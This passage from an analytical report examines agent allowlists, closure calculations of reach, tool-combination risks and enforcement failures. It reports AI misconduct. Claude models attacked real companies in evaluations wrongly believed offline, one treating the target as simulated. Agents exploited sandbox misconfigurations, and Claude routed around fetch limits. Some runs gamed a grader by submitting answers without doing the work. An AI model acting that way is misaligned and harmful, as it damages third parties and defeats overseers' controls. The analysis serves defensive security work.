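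Suppose 60 of 100 harmful attempts need a destination that is not on the list. The list alone stops those 60 and lets 40 through. If a reviewer catches 83% of those 40, about seven get through. The attempts that get past a list probably look more like ordinary work, so the reviewer may do worse on them. At the 54% miss rate that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code, about 22 would get through instead of 40.

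Adding a second reviewer may achieve much less. The best model Jing and colleagues tested wrongly approved only one of 1,215 access requests. Requiring a second model to agree eliminated that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests that the first had approved.

The software company could therefore keep its allowlist and have a reviewer check each reply before the agent posts it on the tracker. The company should also tell the reviewer in writing that replies must not contain code from the private repository, because a customer's bug report is unlikely to mention that rule.

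## Do approved tools combine into unapproved reach?

The four positions rest partly on different guesses about how much an agent can do with a short list of approved components. A company can calculate part of the answer for itself. A default-deny list is nearly enough if each component does only what its entry suggests. If the components can do much more together, the company has to narrow some entries, remove others, or review what the agent does with them.

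### Calculating reach

An agent's reach consists of every component on its allowlist, plus anything the agent can get things already within its reach to act on, whether separately or together. Its reach includes things the agent never contacts directly.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a method for calculating such a set, called a closure. The company writes down a rule for every way in which some components make another one available. It starts with the list, adds whatever the rules allow, and repeats this with the larger set until nothing new appears. If *A* is the list, and a rule (*S*, *T*) means that an agent with everything in *S* also gets *T*, then *C*₀ = *A*, and each later set *C*ᵢ₊₁ is *C*ᵢ plus every *T* whose *S* lies entirely inside *C*ᵢ. With *n* components and *m* rules of at most *k* conditions each, the calculation takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*,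 so even a large company could do it quickly. Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which a provisional patent covers, but the central proof is a few lines long and easy to check.

Suppose the software company's allowlist names the repository, the package mirror, the model provider and the issue tracker, and six rules describe how these behave.

| Round | What joins the set | Reason | Size of the set |
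|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Repository, mirror, model provider, tracker | They are on the list | 4 |
| 1 | Notification service | The tracker uses it to announce new comments | |
| | Public registries | The mirror contacts them for packages it lacks | |
| | Shared package store | The mirror keeps what it fetches there | |
| | Private code in public view | The agent can read the repository and also post on the tracker | 8 |
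| 2 | Customers' inboxes | The notification service writes to them | |
| | Other teams' builds | They install packages from the store | 10 |
| 3 | Nothing | No rule adds anything new | 10 |

The list has four entries, but the agent's reach has ten members.

If the company had reviewed each entry separately and traced all its consequences, it would have found nine of the ten items. The tracker leads to the notification service and the inboxes, and the mirror leads to the registries, the store and the other builds. The repository and the model provider lead to nothing else by themselves. The company would have missed the public exposure of private code, which requires both the repository and the tracker and is probably the item it cares about most.

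Spera proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. This happens only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had just one, the entries on the list could reach no more together than they do separately, so reviewing each entry separately would be enough.

Such rules seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool use. That figure measures how often ordinary work needs several tools at once, not how often the result is harmful.

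The problem is also older than agents, as Spera acknowledges. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) deals with networks of computers that have each passed a security assessment. An opponent may still be able to use the connections between them to pass data improperly across the network.

The company can use the same calculation to compare repairs. If it removes the mirror, the reach falls from ten to six. If it keeps the mirror but lets the agent fetch only packages already in the store, the reach falls to seven, because the agent can no longer make the mirror contact the registries or change the store.

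That comparison holds only if the agent can't take over the mirror. If it can, as agents did at OpenAI, it can again reach everything the mirror can contact. The company should therefore do the calculation twice, once for the functions each component is meant to have and once assuming the agent controls the component. The first result covers mistakes and planted instructions that use ordinary functions. The second shows how much the company depends on the quality of someone else's software. In that second calculation, removal reduces reach much more than narrowing does.

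### Pairs and longer sequences

The calculation is quick once the rules exist, but somebody has to find them. An agent with 20 tools has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of tools that might combine. The order often matters too, because a message can disclose a file's contents only if the agent has already read the file. Counting order, there are 380 pairs, 6,840 sequences of three different tools and 116,280 sequences of four.

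At five minutes each, a reviewer could check the 190 pairs in two working days, but the sequences of four would take nearly five years. The closure calculation follows chains automatically, so a company doesn't need to check every sequence. It does need to know which tools can feed which others, and reviewing the 20 tools one by one doesn't show that.

### What the classical results rule out

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They described a computer's permissions as a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something they might use, and each cell holds rights such as "read" or "own". A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that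 did not contain it before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. They showed how to build a permission system that imitates any computer program, using one row for each cell of the program's memory. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the program reaches its final state. A procedure that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any program will reach its final state, which is known to be impossible.

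The theorem does not stop anyone from settling a particular case, as Harrison and colleagues point out. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give a simple example. Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. Only one command gives out the right to read, and whoever uses it must already have that right. So nobody can ever obtain it, however many commands they run. The right to own does leak, because Alice can create a new file and own that. (Tripunitara and Li also corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands.)

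Other researchers looked for restricted systems that are easier to check. The take-grant model, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, developed further, draws permissions as a graph and allows only four kinds of change:

- A user with the "take" right over something can copy any right it holds.
- A user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user holds.
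- A user can create something new and have rights over it.
- A user can give up rights.

With these rules fixed, a program can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether one party could ever obtain a given right. The model is easy to check partly because it is crude. It can't express a rule that lets a user read a file but forbids the user from passing that right to someone they have "grant" over.

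Snyder also analyses theft, in which someone obtains a right that no original holder ever passes on. A holder may still help in other ways and "could be duped into participating". An approved service that does what the agent asks without sharing its credentials is in much the same position.

The 1976 theorem is no obstacle for a small fixed list. The software company's graph has ten members and six rules, and the rules only add members, so the calculation has to end. More generally, Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is decidable when commands can't create anything, although the hardest cases, which need complex commands that both add and delete rights, probably take exponential time.

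An agent creates programs and files. The company can still keep its graph finite by treating the whole sandbox as one component, as long as everything the agent starts there inherits the sandbox's limits. If the agent can open accounts or launch other agents outside the sandbox, the graph grows while the agent works. That makes checking harder but not necessarily impossible, because the take-grant model allows creation and is still easy to check.

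A missing rule is a bigger problem for a company than undecidability. A proof that private code can't become public holds only for the graph someone drew. OpenAI could have analysed its sandboxes perfectly and still missed the message board if nobody had included the rule that agents could leave notes on the mirror.

### Combinations in 10,121 MCP servers

In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues tried to find the missing rules automatically. They used a system called SCAN-MCP to examine 10,121 public MCP servers, which offer 90,200 tools.

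1. SCAN-MCP finds the code that runs each tool. It sets a tool aside if it can't match the tool to its code, which happened with about 11% of them.
2. A model summarises where each tool gets its input and which sensitive operations it performs, such as writing files or using the network.
3. The model then considers every ordered pair of tools on the same server. It judges whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second, and whether the first could create a condition that the second needs. If either is true, SCAN-MCP links the two tools.
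4. An ordinary program follows the links. It keeps sequences of up to four tools that start with input an outsider could influence and end with a sensitive operation.
5. A model drafts a test for each remaining candidate and states what effect the test should have. SCAN-MCP counts the result as a report.

SCAN-MCP also looks for flaws in single tools. Of its 27,123 reports, 8,422 (31%) depended on a combination of tools. Many reports overlap, and when Zha and colleagues merged those with the same code version, final tool and type of flaw, the share fell to 27%.

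They then drew a sample of 100 servers, which had 150 reports, and tried to reproduce each predicted effect in an isolated virtual machine.

| Type of report | Reports in the sample | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 130 | 105 (81%) |
| A combination of tools | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| All | 150 | 124 (83%) |

Zha and colleagues also ran the final tool in each of the 19 confirmed combinations by itself, from the same starting point. It never produced the effect, which is good evidence that the combinations mattered. Three existing scanners, which examined tools one at a time, reported no combinations on the same servers.

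Each of the 8,422 reports is a model's prediction, and people tested only 20 of them. They confirmed 19, but that 95% rate can't be assumed to hold for the other reports. The 19 confirmed cases came from nine servers, and none of the 20 tested reports came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of the combination reports in the full collection.

The total could also be too low. Some reports failed only because the researchers lacked a login or storage service the test required. With SCAN-MCP's filters off, they confirmed another 44 flaws on the same 100 servers, including eight combinations, but had to go through 369 more reports to find them.

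An earlier study, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, September 2025), classified 1,062 of 12,230 MCP tools (8.7%) as exploitable in such combinations.

The later analysis does show that the number of tool pairs is no longer much of a reason to leave them unchecked. At the prices Zha and colleagues report, a model could assess all 380 ordered pairs of 20 tools for about 16 cents, though finding out which of its answers are right would cost more.

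### Three ways to combine

Components can combine through the agent, through a service that acts for it, or through storage that several agents share. A company needs different defences for each.

An agent can read data with one tool and write it with another, so data can move between two tools that have no connection to each other.

Approved tools can combine into unapproved reach without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 147 tasks using eight trusted MCP servers, with fake credentials planted in the files, databases and web pages. It focused on tasks, such as writing a summary or a script, that an agent could complete without copying a credential. In 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent still carried sensitive data across a boundary. The rate also varied widely by route. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from zero on some routes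 to 74.4% on another, and data from web browsers was the most likely to spread.

These rates include cases where no data leaves the company, such as when an agent copies a credential from a configuration file into a report on the same machine. The tasks were also designed to expose the agent to secrets, and the models tested are some way behind the best by late 2026. With more specific instructions, one model's rate fell to 0.3% while it still completed most of its tasks, but this worked less well on other models.

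The database tool and GitHub client that Ravindran and Deochake describe are unsafe only when the agent uses them in an order that would send records out, so vetting the tools one at a time doesn't help. The company often needs both tools, so it can't remove either. This data-flow risk supports both narrowing allowlist entries with information-flow rules and judging each action as it happens.

**A service acting for its caller.** The agent asks an approved service to do something that the service is allowed to do but the agent is not, as in the confused deputy problem. The agent never handles the data or the credentials.

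Harrison and colleagues show why this is easy to overlook with an example in which a user reads a file through another user who has access to it. The command gives the first user the right to read the file, then deletes that right. The permission table is the same before and after, although the data could have moved in between. Similarly, a company's allowlist looks the same whether or not an approved service can reach further than the agent.

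The case for removing routes is strongest with this kind of combination. Narrowing them also works if the service reliably checks who is asking and for what. A reviewer that sees only the agent's request may not know what the service will do with it.

One agent can leave something in shared storage, such as a file, a database or a memory, and another agent can later act on it. Each agent may stay within its allowlist, and a reviewer who watches only one session sees only half of what happened.

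*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which one agent searches the web and another sends email. The first can hand work to the second, and both use the same stored memory. Ordinary source-code analysis can miss the connection because neither tool calls the other. AgentFlow's graph includes the memory, the handover and the approval that the email tool requires.

Removal is also the better option for shared storage, though the company may only need to remove the sharing. If each run gets its own copy of the store and the company deletes that copy afterwards, the agent can still use storage but can't pass data to other runs through it. If agents have to share a memory, a monitor must follow data from one session to the next.

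Default deny still helps, because without it the calculation of an agent's reach would have to start from the whole internet. But the length of an allowlist is a poor guide to that reach, so defenders of default deny need another way to show that the damage has a limit.

### Measuring reach in real deployments

The existing studies do not show how much reach a typical company's agent has. Zha and colleagues analysed every tool on each server, but a company may allow only a few of those tools, which would prevent many of the combinations. They also left out combinations across servers, which are possible when an agent is connected to several.

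AgentFlow analyzes programs whose developers fix the set of tools in the source code. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 such programs and found 238 cases in which untrusted text could influence a powerful tool. AgentFlow maps what a program's structure permits, so some of these cases may never occur in practice. The study excludes products such as Claude Code, whose users choose the tools.

For those products, researchers need to know which tools people install together. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched public code repositories for files that declare a project's MCP servers. They collected 9,200 declarations and matched 5,975 to known servers. They leave open which servers tend to appear together, but others could study this with their data. A researcher could take each project's declared servers, look for links across the whole set, and test a sample of the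 results by hand.

That would still be an estimate, because a project may declare a server and never use it, and public repositories may not resemble a bank's or hospital's private systems. To settle the question, companies would have to record which components their agents can use, work out what those components can act on, and let testers check the result in an isolated copy of the system.

Default deny would be enough for most deployments if their measured reach were only slightly larger than the allowlist. If a few shared services accounted for most of the excess, companies could remove or isolate those services. Narrower allowlist entries would help most if the excess came from unused functions. If it came mainly from pairs of tools that the work requires, companies would need rules about data or a review of each action.

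## Does enforcement match the written list?

Any calculation of an agent's reach starts from a list and assumes that the system enforces it, but sometimes the system doesn't. A product may act on a file before checking whether it should, keep running without its sandbox, or ignore a policy file that contains a typo. In the most serious cases, agents had internet access while their operators believed they had no network access at all.

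### A faulty check or an over-broad entry

Failures fall into two kinds, depending on whether the written list permitted the request that did the damage. If the list forbade the request but it went through, the check was faulty, and somebody has to repair the software or its configuration. If the list permitted the request, the check worked correctly, and somebody has to narrow or remove the entry that allowed it.

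Files leaked from Claude Cowork because an allowlist entry was too broad, even though the proxy checked that entry correctly. Anthropic says that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but it also counts its custom proxy as the piece that failed, and concludes that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest layer. The standard isolation tools around the proxy did not fail. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but Cowork is poor evidence for it, because a flawless proxy with the same list would have let the same files out.

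Testers can find a faulty check by sending requests that the list forbids. These tests won't reveal an entry that is too broad, because the list itself allows the harmful request.

### Settings read before the user trusts a project

When a developer opens a project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. The project may contain its own settings, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. A developer would naturally assume that these settings don't take effect until they answer.

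Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic's disclosure programme received three reports of flaws that broke this assumption. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before it asked the question. In the most direct case, an attacker's hook could run on the machine of a developer who had only opened the project to review someone's proposed change. The other two flaws were similar. Anthropic describes no attack on a real user.

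Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user accepts the folder before reading or running project settings. It advises other developers to be as wary of opening a project or loading its configuration as of a request from the internet.

The check came too late, although the question and the developer's lists were sound. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access also applies during start-up, a stage designers can easily forget because the program has not begun its ordinary work.

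### Traffic that never passes the proxy

An egress proxy can refuse only the requests that reach it. Some model providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the providers' own servers. When an agent uses hosted search, its request goes to the provider, which is on the allowlist, and the provider runs the search from its own network. An agent restricted to three listed destinations can therefore still read pages from all over the web, including pages in which an attacker has planted instructions, and its search terms may contain the company's data.

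Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this problem in SplitBench, a system that grades coding agents while preventing them from tampering with the grading. The agent works in an environment with no direct route out. It can reach at most two other programs:

- **A relay** forwards the agent's requests to the model provider and adds the credentials itself, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. By default the relay forwards only requests for the model's output. This shuts off hosted tools, and also the provider's file storage, where one run could leave something for another.
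- **An egress proxy** admits the domains that the task lists, if it lists any. Like Claude Code's proxy, it refuses an approved name that leads to an internal address. It also refuses a connection whose encryption set-up names a different host.

Firewall rules on the host machine stop both programs from reaching that machine or private network addresses, even if an attacker takes them over.

GitHub also keeps the provider's credential away from its agents, but an agent can still request a hosted search through a relay that holds the credential. SplitBench closes this route by restricting what the relay forwards. An operator can switch hosted tools back on, but Houlamy and colleagues warn that the network policy then does not cover those tools' traffic.

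Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains even when everything works as designed. Approving a domain gives the agent access to the whole service behind it, because the proxy can read a connection's destination but not its contents. SplitBench can therefore check an over-broad entry correctly and still allow harm. Houlamy and colleagues suggest approving individual requests rather than whole domains.

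The experiments by Houlamy and colleagues provide little evidence about how well the network design resists attack. An adversarial agent made 360 attempts to pass tasks without solving them, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench. But its instructions prohibited it from attacking the relay or the proxy or escaping its container, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from working. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code for those parts themselves.

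A policy can also miss some of the places where an agent runs. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a consultancy's guide from October 2026, notes that the local sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app does not apply to cloud sessions or remote hosts. In July, GitHub (2026) extended a separate set of central policies to the app and to its cloud agent, and called any client outside a company's policy "a gap". The fix is tedious but simple. A company has to list every place its agents can run and every tool they can call, and mark which of these each control covers.

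Even when a request goes through a proxy, the proxy may not identify its real destination. Anthropic warned in its November 2025 documentation for Claude Code's sandbox that the proxy checked domains without inspecting the traffic, and that a connection could in some cases disguise where it was going. Organisations that need stricter checks can use their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. Limits on a fetch tool can also fail. Anthropic found that Claude got around them through intermediary services.

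### Products that carry on without a sandbox

GitLab's agents can run in automated jobs. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, these jobs can be sandboxed only if the job's software image includes Anthropic's open-source sandbox program and the job has enough system privileges to use it. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the agent without the sandbox and writes a warning in the job's log.

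An administrator can enter up to 500 permitted domains on GitLab's settings page, but none of those settings apply to a job that runs without a sandbox. The agent in that job can contact anything the runner can reach. GitLab chose this behaviour so that work continues, and its documentation says so without describing any harm from it. A warning in the job log is reasonable when somebody is watching, but an unattended job may finish long before anyone opens the log.

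GitLab offers a stricter setting that makes a job fail if the sandbox is unavailable, and projects cannot turn it off. However, the setting relies on a component that a project with its own software image can replace, so GitLab says it cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. It also suggests a firewall on the machine or cluster where the jobs run, which is more reliable because it applies whether or not the sandbox starts.

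Claude Code and OpenShell have similar permissive defaults, as noted earlier. By contrast, according to Convective, the Copilot app's local sandbox, which GitHub released in September 2026, stops with an error if it cannot start.

A sandbox can also start in a weakened form. Claude Code has a mode for running inside containers that lack certain privileges. Anthropic says this mode "considerably weakens security" and is suitable only where something else provides the isolation. A company that only checks whether the sandbox is running would not notice this.

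Even when GitLab's sandbox works normally, it may enforce a different list from the one on the administrator's screen. GitLab permits a few destinations that nobody can remove, including the company's own GitLab site. If the administrator lets projects extend the list, GitLab adds each project's domains to the administrator's. Otherwise, GitLab ignores the domains that a project permits in its own file, and the project's owner may wrongly believe that the agent can reach them.

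### Policy files that have no effect

A large company can use a single settings file to control GitHub Copilot, including, for example, which plugins developers may install and whether they may bypass approval prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it every hour. For the settings it supports, the file overrides users' own choices.

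On September 25, 2026, GitHub released a validator for this file. Its reason, quoted by Convective, was that malformed JSON (the file's format) and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". In that case, the administrator would believe that every developer was working under the policy while Copilot ignored some or all of it. Probably nobody would notice, because developers rarely complain about a missing restriction.

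Every setting in the file is optional, so a misspelled setting may look like one the company chose to leave out, and administrators can't spot the mistake by checking that the file is complete. A validator can catch broken syntax and unknown names, but it can't confirm that a particular program has loaded the rules. Convective therefore advises companies to start a new session after each change and check the rules from inside it. A program that is already running may also keep the old rules for up to an hour, because the rules refresh hourly.

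Unconfigured settings cause a related problem. GitHub (2025) fixed a fault in which organisations within an enterprise sometimes saw the wrong options for a Copilot policy that the enterprise had left unconfigured. Such policies now default to disabled. However, GitHub did not change the affected policies that organisations had already enabled, to avoid interrupting anyone's work, so some of the unintended permissions remained. Convective reports that from October 22, 2026, Copilot features that an enterprise leaves unconfigured, including MCP servers, began to follow the enterprise's global default. The effect of leaving a setting unconfigured could therefore change over time.

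### Environments wrongly believed to be offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the failure with the worst consequences. In the evaluations, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open.

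After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

| Model | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
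| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials leaked from a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

None of these models had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third at the time of its report.

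A fourth incident came to light in August, dating from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had missed it by leaving out a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. So for about six months, environments that Anthropic believed were offline had internet access at least some of the time. Each of the seven runs included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor watching for outside connections would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

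The false statement in the instructions probably made things worse, since the models could cite it as a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. It withdrew that judgement in September, after concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Both conclusions can be true, and the second matters more for containment because a working block would have stopped all seven runs whatever the models believed.

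Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and wants limits phrased as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. It also built a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

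Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various errors in how people had configured the sandbox, though none led to a compromise outside it.

These incidents also show that removing routes needs testing as much as a list of permitted destinations does. The operators believed they had removed every route to the internet, which is the strictest policy possible.

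### Testing the boundary before each run

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how security policies affect coding agents' work. Its strictest policy permits 205 domains plus the address of the agent's own vendor, makes most of the file system read-only and withholds administrator privileges. Because a restriction that silently failed would have spoiled the measurement, a set of probes tests each agent's sandbox before the agent starts. The table applies the three kinds of probe to the software company.

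| Kind of probe | What it confirms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Each restriction blocks what it should | A request to an unlisted site fails |
| Adversarial | The restriction holds when a program tries to avoid it | The same request fails when it comes from a program that another program started |
| Enablement | Permitted operations still work | The installer can fetch a package from the mirror |

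If a required probe fails, Davidovich and colleagues discard the attempt as an infrastructure error and start again in a fresh sandbox. If they can't establish a restriction, the agent doesn't run. The probes remove their own traces before the agent begins.

The enablement probes matter for security as well as convenience. A sandbox with a broken network connection blocks every request, so it would pass every direct network probe even if the allowlist didn't work. Somebody might then repair the connection and never learn whether the list works.

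A direct probe would very likely have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations, and it would expose a GitLab job that had started without its sandbox. It would reveal a malformed policy file only if it tested a rule that the file had failed to apply. It would miss Claude Code's start-up flaw unless the test included opening an untrusted project. It would also miss hosted search if it tested only the sandbox's own connections, so a tester has to try each of the agent's tools too.

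A probe before the run can't detect a rule that stops working later. Convective, which sells this kind of work, recommends keeping the tests in a script and running them after every change, because a software update can quietly disable a rule. Monitoring covers the run itself. When Anthropic tested its new monitors against the incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that ran only afterwards and also read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A plain record of outgoing connections isn't affected by the model's reasoning.

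### How often enforcement fails

Published failures show how enforcement can go wrong, but not how often it does. A model broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that figure doesn't measure how many environments were open, because an open environment produces no incident if the model never tries the connection. Anthropic mentions "various" configuration errors but gives no count, and GitLab's documentation explains when a job runs without its sandbox but not how often this happens.

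Routine tests could supply the missing figures. Davidovich and colleagues already log the attempts they discard. Their main experiment ran 12 combinations of model and software on 89 tasks, three times under each of two restrictive policies, for a total of 6,408 valid runs. Each run had its own sandbox.

Suppose a company probed the same number of sandboxes and found no failures. If the true failure rate were *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* sandboxes would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*n*. The company could then be fairly confident that fewer than one sandbox in 2,100 had a fault that its probes could detect. If it started 10,000 sandboxes a day without probing them, it might still run up to five agents a day in sandboxes with such a fault.

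To settle the question, operators would have to publish how many environments they tested, how many failed in each class, how long each fault lasted and which default settings were in use. GitLab could also count the jobs that ran with its warning, and GitHub could count the policy files its validator rejects.

If such rates were very low across many companies, defenders of default deny could treat a written list as a real limit and should put most of their remaining effort into its entries. If failures were common, a second boundary that fails independently, such as a firewall on the host, would help more than finer rules in the same proxy, because those rules stop working whenever the proxy does.

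## What do allowlists cost in lost work and upkeep?

If the software company's agent needs a file from a site that isn't on its allowlist, the task may fail. If the agent asks for access instead, somebody has to answer the request, decide whether the site belongs on the list and, if so, keep the entry up to date. To avoid this work, the company may approve far more sites than its agents need, which adds risk.

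There is good evidence on failed tasks, although it mostly concerns network limits combined with other restrictions. The evidence on labour is much weaker.

### Twelve agents under three policies

In August 2026, Davidovich and colleagues published results from running their twelve agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software and repairing code repositories. They compared their two restrictive policies with an open one that gave the agent administrator rights and let it write anywhere and contact any site. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy added the list of 205 domains, the read-only files and further limits on privileges.

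| Model | Success, open | Success, no administrator rights | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
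| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Average | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss, an average of 12 percentage points. The network list, the read-only files and the tighter privileges together added only two more. Four models did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the middle one, so a difference that small may be due to chance for any single model.

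A network allowlist might lower task success by more than two points on its own. No policy applied the list alone, so the measured drop leaves out any tasks that the list would have blocked but that already failed without administrator rights.

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. Six required the agent to write somewhere the policy protects, such as a system directory. Only one was impossible because of the network list, which blocked a file the task needed from Hugging Face. Thirteen runs passed that task anyway by submitting the expected number, which the grader accepted without checking that the agent had done the work. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

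Davidovich and colleagues also replayed each task's reference solution under the strictest policy. The solution still worked for 50 tasks, and agents' success rate on those barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). It broke for 32 tasks that could still be solved another way, and the success rate on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The network list helped to break 17 of those 32 solutions and was the only cause in six. A company could likewise replay jobs that people have already done to predict where a policy will disrupt work.

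### Why so few tasks needed a new entry

The reference solutions use 30 domains, but only nine were on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues chose not to add the other 21. For all but one of the affected tasks, an agent could still get what it needed from a listed site. For example, the list blocked the main archive of packages for the statistics language R, but an agent could find the same packages on a listed site.

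Some of these substitutes came from places where anyone can publish. The researchers' own solutions took one model's files from copies on GitHub and another's from Amazon's cloud storage. A single entry on the list permits every address under amazonaws.com, where an attacker can also rent storage. This breadth kept the tasks possible, but it makes the list a weaker barrier to exfiltration. A narrower list would probably have made more tasks impossible. The study did not measure how much security the policies provide.

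### How agents respond to a refusal

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. When an agent requested an unlisted site, the proxy returned only an error code. Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) had at least one refusal of some kind.

Of the 5,800 refusals recorded, 5,250 were network refusals. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, and one run had 171. Runs with at least one refusal over privileges averaged 1.4 of those, and runs that tried to write to a protected file averaged one refusal for doing so. About 62% of the network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same run. Package installers often retry automatically, so the model may not have chosen to repeat these attempts.

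The agents rarely gave up on the 82 possible tasks. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Even successful runs used 26% more tokens than matching runs under the open policy.

Davidovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna more closely on two tasks, running each 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strictest. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks under the strictest policy. The success rate fell from 90% to 29% on one task but stayed at 84% on the other, where a company that tracked only success would have missed the added cost. Almost all the extra money went on workarounds, such as building programming tools from source because the agent couldn't install the usual ones.

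A more informative refusal might prevent some of this waste. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avalon-M1* how they trained a model to work in teams of agents. Their egress proxy returns the same error code along with the reason, so tools fail at once instead of hanging. They don't report how much time this saves.

Blocked requests also take up people's time. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request from its Copilot agent, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review a proposed code change. Reviewers may learn from the warning why the work is incomplete, but they still have to decide whether the agent needed the site. But a fixed boundary can also remove other interruptions. Anthropic's sandbox, for example, cut permission prompts by 84%.

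### Stricter rules that cost no tasks

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found no simple relation between reducing an agent's access and losing completed work. The researchers used the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and tested whether each defence would permit various calls that the task didn't need. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for something like an irreversible payment.

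When an allowlist named only the tools each task needed, it blocked nothing the task required but left open 35.5% of the weighted excess. An allowlist of exact arguments left open only 0.2%, but it refused 9% of the required calls even though it was written from the reference solutions.

In practice, a defence has to set permissions without knowing in advance which ones a task needs. In Progent, a model writes an allowlist for each task and updates it as results arrive. In AC4A, a model writes the permissions once, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. When both used the same models, Progent left open 10.3% of the weighted excess and AC4A 11.1%, a difference too small to rank them. Agents completed 87.6% of their tasks both with and without Progent, but under AC4A completion fell from 85.6% to 50.5%.

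The lost work therefore depends heavily on how well the rules fit the task. Updating the rules also matters for security. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its list, the unneeded access it left open rose to about 16%, while the share of required calls it allowed hardly changed. These scores rest partly on the researchers' own judgement, since AgentDojo's built-in checks could confirm only 27% of the labels.

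### Building a list and keeping it current

OpenAI tells Codex users that finding the right domains to allow may take "some trial and error". A company can make this more orderly by managing the list throughout its life cycle.

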